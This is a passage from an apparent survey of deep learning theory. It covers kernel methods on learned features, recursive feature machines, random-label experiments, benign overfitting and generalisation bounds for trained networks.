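If networks predict better because of the features they learn, a kernel method or nearest neighbours should do about as well when given those features. Researchers have tested this by giving these methods features from trained networks and by building kernel methods that learn their own. The results mostly support the idea, but they also show that a network can change its features a great deal without learning anything useful for prediction.

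### Nearest neighbours on a network's features

In the small dataset from the first section, nearest neighbours failed at (1, 1) because (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally close. Suppose we replace every input with its first variable, which determines the label. The distance from (1, 1) to (1, 0) is then zero, and the nearest neighbour gives the right answer, 1. This changes the distance but not the rule for averaging labels.

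Local averaging on photographs can measure distance using a trained network's features instead of pixels. *Growing to See* (2026) describes the usual procedure on ImageNet. The network, with its weights fixed, converts each of the 1.28 million training photographs into a list of numbers, and does the same for each new photograph. The program then finds the k training photographs with the most similar lists and predicts the new photograph's class by a weighted vote among them. Each weight is proportional to exp(c/0.07), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so a neighbour whose cosine is 0.1 higher gets about four times the weight.

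Researchers usually train a linear classifier on the same frozen network too, but its results are not always exactly comparable with those of nearest neighbours. In *Growing to See*, the linear classifier receives the summary list that nearest neighbours uses, plus an average of the features of all image patches.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) found that nearest neighbours works particularly well on features from a vision transformer trained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them through attention layers. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that adjusting all the network's weights to the ImageNet labels was only modestly more accurate than training a linear classifier on frozen features. With features from the largest network in *DINOv3* (2025), which has seven billion weights, a linear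 classifier reaches 99.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.2% for the best fixed kernel in the second section and about 39% for nearest neighbours on raw pixels.

A very simple predictor is therefore enough once the features are good. But this is not a fair test of what causes the gap, because the DINO networks also learned from many other images. The features also didn't depend on the CIFAR-10 labels, so a kernel computed from the frozen network would count as a fixed kernel in the lower bounds of earlier sections. Those bounds show only that no fixed kernel suits every target in certain classes, so a fixed kernel could still suit photographs.

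### The NTK after training

A fairer test takes the features from a network trained on the same examples as the kernel method. The NTK makes this possible, because we can compute it from the trained weights θ_T instead of the initial ones:

K_T(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_T)·∇f(x′; θ_T).

This after-kernel differs much from the initial kernel only if training is rich.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and switched at various points to training the network's linearisation around its current weights. When they switched after three or four passes through the data, the final error was at most a third of the error from linearised training from the initial weights. When they switched after 30 to 90 passes, the final error matched that of 200 passes of ordinary training.

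However, a linearised network starts from the trained network's predictions, so part of this improvement may come from those predictions rather than the features. Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, avoided this problem by using the after-kernel in a support vector machine trained from scratch, without access to the network's predictions. The tasks were to distinguish the two handwritten digits in each of two pairs, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10.

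The after-kernel gave much lower test error than the initial kernel for fully connected networks on digits and for a convolutional network on cats and dogs. For convolutional networks on digits, the initial kernel was already good, so there was little to gain. For much of training, the support vector machine was also more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel. The network caught up later, which suggests that useful features formed before the network fully used them.

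Long also trained networks at different learning rates, each until its training loss fell to 0.01. Larger learning rates produced better after-kernels. This suggests that better features account for at least some of the benefit of a large learning rate. The comparisons in the second section could not separate this effect from ordinary regularisation.

### How much data the features need

Vyas and colleagues measured the same effect across a wide range of sample sizes. They trained a convolutional network on n examples to separate dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, the collection of synthetic images, and then fitted the network's after-kernel to the same n examples. The network and the kernel had almost the same error at every n. This was also true when they fitted the kernel to n fresh examples, so its accuracy does not depend on reusing the labels that the network was trained on.

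In this experiment, the change in the kernel therefore accounts for nearly all of the network's advantage over its initial NTK. Vyas and colleagues also suppressed this change by making the networks wider, which moves training towards the lazy limit, where features stay fixed. With the training set fixed at 4,000 examples, test accuracy first improved with width and then fell back towards that of the infinite-width NTK.

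Vyas and colleagues tested whether a good kernel can be learned from a moderate number of examples and then used as a fixed kernel on any amount of data. They took after-kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 examples and measured the exponent r as the kernels' error fell as n^(−r) with growing sample size n.

| Method | Exponent r | Increase in examples that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
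| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK at the initial weights | 0.185 | 42 times |
| After-kernel from 16,000 examples | 0.103 | 840 times |
| After-kernel from 64,000 examples | 0.097 | 1,300 times |

The after-kernels have the lowest exponents partly because they already predict well from few examples and have less room to improve. But they are also frozen, so they can't improve their features with new data as a network can. In another test, Vyas and colleagues fitted every kernel to 500 examples and varied only the number of examples used to train the network it came from. The kernel's test error kept falling as that number rose from 500 to about a million.

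Fort and colleagues concluded that the kernel changes rapidly in the first few passes through the data and slowly afterwards. Vyas and colleagues plotted error against training time, both on logarithmic scales, and found that the kernel hardly changed for about half a pass, after which its error fell at a steady rate on that scale for the rest of the run. They note that the earlier measurements are compatible with theirs and that the apparent slowdown depends on the choice of scale. Either way, a theory of only the first few gradient steps would miss much of the improvement.

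The after-kernel also cannot explain itself, because we need the trained network to compute it. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, try to include the whole path of training. They build on a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020. For gradient descent in very small steps, the chain rule gives

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ₀) − (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) ℓ′ᵢ(t) dt,

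where K_t is the NTK at time t and ℓ′ᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss on example i at that time. Each example therefore contributes in proportion to how similar its gradients were to those of x during training. Guo and colleagues extend this to SGD and to Adam, another common optimiser, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Their assumptions exclude ReLU networks.

Although the formula has the form of a kernel predictor, the limits of fixed kernels do not apply to networks, because K_t depends on the labels. The formula holds both for networks that generalise and for networks that have memorised random labels, so to explain good generalisation we would need to know why K_t becomes a good kernel for the target.

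### Recursive feature machines

Another approach is to give kernel methods their own way of learning features. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed the recursive feature machine (RFM). It uses a kernel with an adjustable distance,

‖x − z‖²_M = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z),

where M is a d × d matrix. Large values in M make some directions count more, and a zero makes the kernel ignore a direction. The algorithm is:

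1. Set M to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance.
2. Fit kernel regression with the current distance, with or without a ridge penalty, to obtain a predictor f.
3. Calculate the gradient of f with respect to the inputs at every training example, and replace M with (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a few rounds.

The matrix in step 3 is the average gradient outer product. It is large in directions along which the predictions change quickly and zero in those along which they do not change. If f depends only on a·x, every gradient is a multiple of *a*, and the new distance depends only on differences along *a*.

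One round of RFM on the small dataset starts from the earlier KRR fit, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and almost no penalty, which predicted 0.61 at (1, 1), where the right answer is 1. The gradients of that fit at the three training examples are about (0.96, 0), (0.58, 0) and (0.58, 0). Averaging their outer products gives an M with 0.53 for the first variable and 0 for the second. The kernel now treats (1, 1) and (1, 0) as the same point, so the next fit predicts 1 at (1, 1). On the relabelled data, where only the second variable matters, the same calculation removes the first variable instead. RFM is therefore not a linear estimator, because its distance depends on the labels.

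The version of Nadaraya-Watson in the third section used held-out examples to choose such a matrix, whereas RFM calculates it from the previous fit. RFM is not guaranteed to work on every target, because if the first fit captures none of the target's variation along the relevant direction, its gradients will not point that way.

### What recursive feature machines achieve

Radhakrishnan and colleagues based RFM on the hypothesis that, if W is the weight matrix of any layer in a trained fully connected network, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's inputs. They proved this only in restricted settings, such as training on a single example from zero weights. In experiments on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the leading direction in RFM's M had a correlation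 above 0.99 with the leading direction in the network's first layer.

An artificial task shows how much the reweighting can matter. Radhakrishnan and colleagues took 553 photographs of aeroplanes and trucks and added a small star in one corner, white for one class and black for the other. Kernel regression fitted all the training labels but had a test accuracy of only 55.8%. After several rounds of RFM, M gave most weight to the star's pixels and test accuracy reached 100%. The kernel formula and the examples stayed the same, so the change in how distance was measured caused the whole improvement. A fully connected network also learned to use the star, and its test accuracy rose from about 80% to 99.4% long after it had fitted nearly all the training labels.

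The table gives average accuracies on the 121 tables of data.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.4% |
| Laplace kernel | 83.8% |
| NTK | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 82.0% |
| Fully connected network | 79.4% |

RFM without its reweighting is the Laplace kernel, so the 1.6-point difference between them comes from learned features. The benefit was generally larger on bigger datasets. But the fixed kernels already outperformed the network, so there was no gap for learned features to close. The results show that feature learning can help a kernel, but they don't establish that kernels did worse than networks on other tasks because they lacked it.

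*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to larger tables and to targets that depend on different variables in different regions. The algorithm finds the direction in which a first fit varies most, splits the data at the median along it, and repeats this on each part until none has more than about 60,000 examples. It then trains a separate RFM on each part. In one artificial example, the target depends on three variables when x₀ is positive and on three others when x₀ is negative. The algorithm splits on x₀ and finds the right three variables in each half, whereas a single RFM would mark all seven as relevant.

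In a comparison with 31 other methods, including tuned networks, decision-tree methods and a pretrained transformer, xRFM had the best overall results on 100 regression datasets and ranked third on 200 classification datasets. It did significantly better than both ordinary KRR and the original RFM. On 17 larger datasets, with 70,000 to 500,000 examples, it ranked first on regression and second on classification. Splitting the data and using a wider choice of kernels also contributed, so the gain over KRR does not measure the value of learned features alone.

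On tabular data, a kernel method with learned features can match or beat good neural networks. Images and language are harder because RFM learns only a linear reweighting of the raw inputs, which corresponds to a network's first layer. It has no equivalent of the later layers, which build new features from earlier ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open the question of when those deeper features help.

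Some gaps remain on simpler problems too. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies RFM to bring it closer to networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) argues that such kernels also need training data that lacks certain symmetries in order to generalise.

### A kernel method with a sample bound

RFM does not minimise any known objective, which makes it difficult to prove how many examples it needs. Huang, Labarrière and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression*, study a close relative that does. They start from an ordinary kernel k on s variables and apply it after a linear map B, an s × d matrix that reduces the d inputs to s numbers:

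k_B(x, x′) = k(Bx, Bx′).

Hyper-kernel ridge regression chooses the map and the function together, by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²_B

over all maps B up to a fixed size and all functions f in the RKHS of k_B, where ‖f‖_B is the norm of that space. With B fixed, this is KRR. Choosing B from the labels adds feature learning.

Suppose the target is a multi-index model with s relevant directions, f∗(x) = g(B∗x), and belongs to the RKHS of the kernel with the true map B∗. If k has t continuous derivatives, Huang and colleagues prove that the excess risk is at most of order

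d s n^(−ζ), for any ζ below t/(t + s).

The number of variables d affects only the factor in front, not the exponent. For large samples, that factor can be reduced, and the bound is then close to (ds/n)^(t/(t+s)). The number of examples needed for a given risk therefore grows in proportion to ds, the number of entries in B that the method has to learn.

With 1,000 variables, two relevant directions (s = 2) and a kernel with six derivatives (t = 6), the new bound gives an excess risk of 0.01 at about 930,000 examples, ignoring constants. Stone's minimax rate for arbitrary targets with six derivatives would require about 10¹⁶⁹. The bound is probably not the best possible. Huang and colleagues conjecture an exponent of 2t/(2t + s), which would be 0.86 here instead of 0.75.

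A method can therefore escape the curse of dimensionality on these targets without being a neural network in the usual sense. Like a network, it has to learn its directions from the labels, and it may fail to find the best ones. The sample bound assumes that training finds the minimum of the objective, which is not convex in B. Huang and colleagues prove only that the two algorithms they analyse approach a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and this may not be the minimum.

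One algorithm solves the kernel ridge regression problem exactly after each gradient step on B, while the other takes gradient steps on both B and the kernel coefficients. In simulations with 50 variables and three relevant directions, the first was often faster but more likely to get stuck at a poor solution. The researchers tried ten random starting maps each time and kept the most promising one. Allowing 20 directions often gave better predictions than allowing three, even though three are enough to represent the target. The sample bound does not explain this improvement, which resembles the way extra neurons can make a network easier to train.

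### Does more feature learning mean better features?

If learned features cause the advantage, a natural next step is to measure how much a network's features change and predict its accuracy from that. Göring and colleagues tested whether this works. They define the feature-learning gap at n examples as

Δ(n) = test error of the network's NTK − test error of the network.

A positive gap means that the network predicts better than its own NTK, though not necessarily better than every fixed kernel.

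They measured both errors on three tasks. The first was a staircase-like function of 30 inputs, each +1 or −1, whose longest product has seven variables. The second was a degree-five polynomial in three hidden directions of 20 Gaussian inputs. On both, the network's error fell below its NTK's at about 1,000 examples and then became orders of magnitude smaller. The third was CIFAR-10, where the two errors stay close up to about 10,000 examples.

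They then trained networks on the same inputs with the labels shuffled at random. Such a network can fit its training labels but has nothing to learn that would help on new examples. A measure of feature change that indicates useful features should therefore give clearly different values for true and shuffled labels. Göring and colleagues tested three kinds of measure.

Training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 changed its neural tangent kernel (NTK) about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. For a fully connected network on the staircase task, true labels produced a larger change from about 3,000 examples onwards. But rescaling the network's output by a factor of 100 removed this difference and hardly affected the test error.

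Concentration in the last hidden layer was measured by counting how many of the layer's eigenfunctions were needed to account for 95% of the network's output. A small count means that the network relies on a few strong features. The counts did not distinguish true from shuffled labels on either task.

**How neurons share features.** Another measurement was how far each input has its own direction in a hidden layer. With 20,000 staircase examples and true labels, the first layer gave substantial space to a few inputs and almost none to the rest. This pattern did not appear with shuffled labels, and it faded in the deeper layers. It also depended on the scale of the output, and interpreting it requires knowing which inputs are relevant.

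These results are consistent with the experiments with after-kernels. A network trained on shuffled labels also learns features, but they fit random labels and so are useless for predicting new ones. A large change to the initial kernel is therefore not enough for good generalisation. It is not always necessary either, because the initial kernel may already suit the task, as it did for Long's convolutional networks on digits.

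Göring and colleagues also counted how many eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer it took to reproduce the true target instead of the network's own output. On the staircase task, this count did rise and fall with the test error. Fixed kernels likewise generalise better when fewer of their eigenfunctions are needed to reproduce the target. But calculating the count requires the true target, which nobody has on a real task, and the count does not explain why gradient descent so often finds features that match the target.

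## Why do error bounds for trained networks not explain their advantage?

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a network's training error and its error on new data. It can be calculated from quantities such as the size of the network's weights, without knowing the true target. To help explain why networks outperform kernel methods, a bound would have to be small for networks that predict well and large for those that don't. It would also have to depend on something that kernel methods lack. Most bounds fail the first requirement, and an experiment from 2016 shows why.

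### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then trained them again on the same images with random labels, keeping the architecture, learning rate and other settings the same. The networks fitted the random labels almost as easily as the real ones. The researchers had expected training to fail or become much slower, since random labels contain nothing to learn.

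The table shows some of their results without any explicit regularisation. Inception is a convolutional network that combines filters of several sizes.

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.4% |
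| Three hidden layers, fully connected, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.5% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.2% | 0.1% |

The networks also fitted CIFAR-10 labels perfectly when random pixels replaced the photographs. When only some labels were random, the training error was still zero, but the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

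Regularisation did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), Inception V3 still fitted 91.2% of the random ImageNet labels. One smaller network, AlexNet, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when it used weight decay. On true labels, removing all regularisation from Inception V3, including data augmentation, reduced its test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, which is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

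Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d variables. The construction projects the inputs onto a direction in which they all have different values, sorts them, and places one neuron's boundary just before each input. Each neuron is zero on all the earlier inputs, so we can go through the inputs in order and choose each neuron's output weight to fit the next label without changing the earlier fits. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this takes about 103,000 weights, while the small Inception network has 1.6 million.

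These results rule out some kinds of bound as explanations. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of inputs on which a class of classifiers can produce every possible labelling. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best function in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs. Neither depends on the true labels, so if a bound uses either measure for the class of all functions the network can represent, it has the same value for true and random labels. The gap between training and test error with random labels on CIFAR-10 is 90 percentage points. A valid bound must be at least that large, so it is useless for the network trained on true labels.

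The same argument applies to uniform stability, which is the largest change in the loss on any input that replacing one training example can cause, over all possible datasets. This measure depends on the training algorithm but not on the labels.

The experiment doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, because training on random labels may produce very different weights. The PAC-Bayes penalty of Dziugaite and Roy, for example, was about 40 times larger with random labels than with true ones.

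### Kernels and local averages can fit noise too

The ability to fit random labels does not distinguish networks from the older methods. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) used a fast form of SGD to train kernel classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and speech sounds (TIMIT), and counted the passes through the data needed to classify every training example correctly.

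| Kernel | Labels | MNIST | SVHN | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | true | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplace | random | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian | true | 20 | 46 | 7 |
| Gaussian | random | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

Zhang and colleagues found that a ReLU network takes roughly three times as long to fit random labels as true ones. The Laplace kernel fits random labels about as readily as the network does, while the Gaussian kernel takes much longer. Yet the two kernels have similar test errors when trained on true labels, so how easily a method fits random labels is a poor guide to how well it predicts.

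Kernels can also fit noisy labels and still predict well. Belkin and colleagues tested kernel classifiers on an artificial problem with two overlapping classes, where the best possible error is 15.9%. Classifiers that fitted every training label stayed within five percentage points of the best possible error, even with extra label noise.

Bounds for kernels break down here just as bounds for networks do. Belkin and colleagues proved that if the labels are noisy, any function that fits them with a fixed margin has an RKHS norm, for the Gaussian kernel, of at least

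A exp(B n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants. The proof counts how many labellings the functions below a given norm can produce. That capacity grows only with a power of the logarithm of the norm, so fitting n noisy labels requires an enormous norm. Most bounds for kernel methods grow with some power of the norm, so they go to infinity as n grows, even though the actual error stays near the best possible.

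The one-nearest-neighbour rule fits all its training labels by construction. With plenty of data, the nearest example is almost at the same point as the new input, so their labels come from nearly the same distribution. If the less likely of two possible labels has probability p at that point, the example's label differs from the input's with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the rule's error rate. The best possible error rate is p, so the rule's error rate is at most twice that. When p = 0.1, it is 0.18.

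Some local averages that interpolate do better still. One is Nadaraya-Watson with weights proportional to 1/‖x − xᵢ‖^d. At a training input the weight is infinite, so the method returns that input's label. Elsewhere, the k-th nearest example has weight roughly proportional to 1/k, because the number of examples within a distance r grows like r^d. These weights add up to about ln n, so at a typical input the nearest example has only about 1/ln n of the total. The combined share of examples beyond any fixed distance also shrinks like 1/ln n. Both the noise and the bias therefore disappear as n grows, but very slowly. With 10,000 examples, the nearest label still has about a tenth of the total weight.

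### When is fitting noise harmless?

Researchers use the term benign overfitting when a method fits noisy labels exactly and its excess risk still goes to zero. Bartlett and colleagues (2019) found conditions for this in linear regression with more features than examples, where the method picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, restate the conditions in terms of the variances μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … of the inputs along their principal directions. Two quantities measure how many directions remain after the first k:

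r_k = (Σ μᵢ)/μ_(k+1) and R_k = (Σ μᵢ)²/Σ μᵢ²,

with every sum over i > k. If the remaining variances are all equal, both are simply the number of remaining directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Overfitting is benign if

r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_(k*)

all go to zero as n grows. The last two conditions are also necessary.

The data must have a few strong directions, far fewer than n, and a very large number of weak ones, far more than n. The strong directions carry the signal. The method fits the noise through small adjustments along the weak directions, and these adjustments nearly cancel out on a new input.

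The effect appears in the error formula for kernel regression from the fourth section. With 1,000 examples, there are ten directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.001. The target lies along one of the strong directions and has an average square of 1. There is no ridge penalty, so the method fits all the noise. The formula gives an expected test error of about 1.02 × (σ² + 0.008), where σ² is the noise variance, so fitting all the noise increases the error by only about 2%. If there are only 1,500 weak directions, the factor rises from 1.02 to 2.97, and the test error is almost three times the noise variance.

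Overfitting is also harmful when the variances μᵢ are proportional to i^(−a) with a > 1. In that case r_k is about k/(a − 1), so k* must grow in proportion to n for r_k to reach a fixed multiple of n, and k*/n does not go to zero. This agrees with Lai and colleagues' proof for very wide networks with one input variable, whose NTK has a = 2, although the linear theorem assumes better-behaved features than a kernel usually has.

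Rotation-invariant kernels on a high-dimensional sphere are closer to the benign case. When the number of examples n is well between d^k and d^(k+1), where d is the input dimension, there are far fewer independent polynomials of degree up to k than examples, and far more of degree k + 1. Those of degree k + 1 all have the same eigenvalue. Together they can fit the noise with little effect on predictions at new points, so kernel ridge regression needs hardly any ridge penalty.

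Whether overfitting is harmless depends on the eigenvalues and the number of examples. Networks, kernels and local averages can all interpolate without much harm under suitable conditions. Belkin and colleagues conclude that depth is unlikely to play a significant role in this.

### Bounds from weight norms and margins

After the random-label experiment, many researchers looked for bounds that depend on the trained weights. A typical one applies to a network of L layers and width m, with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L that started at Z₁, …, Z_L. For any margin γ > 0, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a term of order

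(B L √m/(γ√n)) × ‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂ × √(Σ ‖W_l − Z_l‖²_F/‖W_l‖²₂),

where B is the largest length of any input. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The product of spectral norms limits how much a small change in an early layer can grow by the time it reaches the output. The last factor measures how far training moved the weights.

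Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on MNIST with fully connected networks five layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide. They trained each network until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, and varied only the number of examples, n. The test error fell like n^(−0.43). The distance the weights moved grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, so the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, with ten times as much data, the test error falls by nearly two thirds, while the bound becomes almost five times as large.

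Those experiments used SGD on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. But even a bound that shrinks as the training set grows can be far too large. In Li and Xu (2026), *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, a standard measure based on spectral norms and margins was between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶ for fully connected networks trained on MNIST.

A loose bound could still be informative if it ranked predictors correctly, but norms don't reliably do this. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, and the resulting predictor had a test error of 1.2% and a norm of about 220. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the error fell to 0.6% but the norm rose to 390.

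Jiang and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2020, testing more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Many norm-based measures were poor at ranking the networks by how well they generalised, and some tended to be larger for networks that generalised better. Measures of how flat the training loss is around the trained weights did best. Later that year, Dziugaite and colleagues argued that averaging over many experiments can hide the settings in which a measure fails, and they recommended judging a measure by its worst performance across settings.

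### An example where uniform convergence fails

Most of the norm bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means they limit the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. Shrinking the class can tighten such a bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example where the bound stays loose even when the class contains only the functions that training produces.

Each input has two parts. The first contains the signal and equals 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1. Its weights are then

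w₁ = 2nu on the signal and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ on the noise,

where zᵢ is the noise part of example i.

When n = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000, the signal adds 4 in favour of the correct label on a new input, while the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is therefore wrong about three times in 100,000.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the signal still adds 4 in favour of the correct label. But w₂ contains yᵢzᵢ, so the reversed noise adds about −32, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

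Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set was as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound can ignore a small share of the possible training sets, but ignoring one set from every such pair would mean ignoring half of them. The bound must therefore cover at least one classifier together with its reversed set. That classifier gets every example in the reversed set wrong, yet its test error is almost zero. So the bound has to be close to 1, even though every classifier in the class predicts almost perfectly.

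Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 neurons. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the test error fell like 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, producing a dataset as likely as the original. The network got all of these points wrong, because its decision boundary bends around each training point. They conjecture that trained deep networks also have boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training data.

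Nagarajan and Kolter note that this result applies only to training without explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, and to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. The reversed set is a problem only because the classifier does worse on it than on new data, which a one-sided bound would allow. But nearly all existing techniques give two-sided bounds, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds fail on their examples too.

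The classifier in the main example is linear, so it is a kernel method. The failure of uniform convergence there therefore cannot explain why networks do better than kernels.

### Two ways to rescue uniform convergence

Negrea and colleagues apply uniform convergence to a different predictor that is close to the trained one. If h is the trained predictor and q the substitute, then

R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(q)] + [R(q) − R̂(q)] + [R̂(q) − R̂(h)],

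where R is risk and R̂ is empirical risk. Uniform convergence only has to control the middle bracket. For linear regression that interpolates, they take q to be the predictor that the same method would have produced from labels without noise. It does not fit the noisy labels, so the last bracket is the average squared noise, about σ². The first bracket is the harm caused by fitting the noise, which they calculate directly. They prove that uniform convergence fails for h but works for q under the conditions for benign overfitting.

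Nobody can compute this q on real data, because that requires the labels without noise. The method shows how a proof can proceed but does not give a numerical error bound for a trained network. For a variant of the example with reversed noise, Negrea and colleagues build a different substitute that ignores a few bits of information about the training data.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, keep the original predictor but consider only functions that fit the training data exactly. A reversed training set causes no difficulty because the classifier does not fit it. Their bound, for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, depends on the Gaussian width of the class, which measures how far the class extends in a random direction. The bound recovers the result of Bartlett and colleagues that overfitting can be benign when it is applied to all weight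 vectors up to a given length.

The restriction to Gaussian data matters because, as *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) shows, any bound of a commonly used type must sometimes be very loose for the same kind of linear predictor. The paper's argument suggests using complexity measures that account for the distribution of the data. Both replies concern simple models, and neither gives a useful bound for the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained.

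### Bounds from compression

Another approach avoids norms altogether and measures how short a description of the network can be. For one fixed function f and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that the risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Now take a countable list of functions and give each a prior probability P(f) before seeing the data, so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. If we allow function f a failure probability of δP(f), the total is at most δ. Solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list satisfies

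R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

If a code fixed in advance describes f in b bits, we can set P(f) = 2^(−b), so ln(1/P(f)) is about 0.69b. A network with a short description therefore has a small gap, however many weights it has.

The requirement is hard to meet with small datasets. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a description no longer than about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. The small Inception network takes up 53 million bits when stored at 32 bits per weight, which gives a bound of about 19 on the gap. Researchers therefore train highly compressible networks, for instance by restricting the weights to a small random subspace and rounding them.

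This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. Given the images, 50,000 random labels from ten classes take about 166,000 bits to describe. A network that reproduces them all typically needs a description at least this long, so its bound is above 1.

Larger datasets allow much longer descriptions of the network. For a language model with seven billion 16-bit weights, trained on a trillion words, the bound on the gap between training and test error in next-word prediction would be about 0.2 without any compression if the words were independent examples. But words in the same document are far from independent, so a valid bound has to treat whole documents as examples or allow for the dependence. It also requires a bounded loss, and the usual training loss for language models is unbounded.

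Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds of this type for image classifiers in 2022 and for language models in 2024. Li and Xu accept that such bounds can certify particular trained networks, but object that the bounds treat the network largely as a black box. A short description of a network limits the gap between its training and test error, but does not explain why training finds a network that is both compressible and accurate.

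The bound also does not show that networks are better than kernels. A KRR predictor has one coefficient for each training example, so its description may be long and its bound may be vacuous even when its actual error is low.

### Counting the directions that features use

Compression bounds need a countable list of functions, but weights vary continuously, and a single exact setting usually has a prior probability of zero. Li and Xu replace the probability of one function with that of a ball around it. If π is the prior and B(f, ε) contains all functions whose losses are within ε of those of f, on average, their bound on the gap has the form

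ε + √(ln(1/π(B(f, ε)))/n),

apart from constants and a small extra term. They call ln(1/π(B(f, ε))) the pointwise dimension of f. A larger ball has a higher prior probability, which reduces the second term, but it also increases the first. Each trained network has its own dimension, so the bound can differ between a network that generalises and one that memorises.

For deep fully connected networks, they show that the gap is at most about

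√((1/n) Σ_l (d_l + d_(l−1)) r_l),

where d_l is the width of layer l, and r_l is the number of directions in which the features entering layer l vary appreciably. The widest MNIST network in their experiments has a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and so about 17 million weights. The features entering it vary appreciably in only 12 directions, so the layer adds just 98,000 to the sum. The proof does not require the weights to stay near their starting values, so it also covers rich training.

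The full theorem depends on the features of new data as well as those of the training examples. To compute the bound from the training data alone, we have to assume that the features of new inputs also barely vary in the directions where the training features barely vary. Li and Xu leave open how to verify this assumption for trained networks. Their experiments also replace the true sensitivity of later layers with a product of spectral norms, which does not always give a valid upper bound.

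The table compares their measured dimension, the square root of that dimension divided by n, and the actual gap between training and test error. The square root leaves out constants and the term ε. The fully connected networks use 60,000 MNIST images, and the ResNets use 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Dimension | √(dimension/n) | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64 | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 33 | 0.021 |
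| Fully connected, width 4,096 | 4.8 × 10⁷ | 28 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-20 | 8.8 × 10⁶ | 13 | 0.075 |
| ResNet-110 | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 7 | 0.058 |

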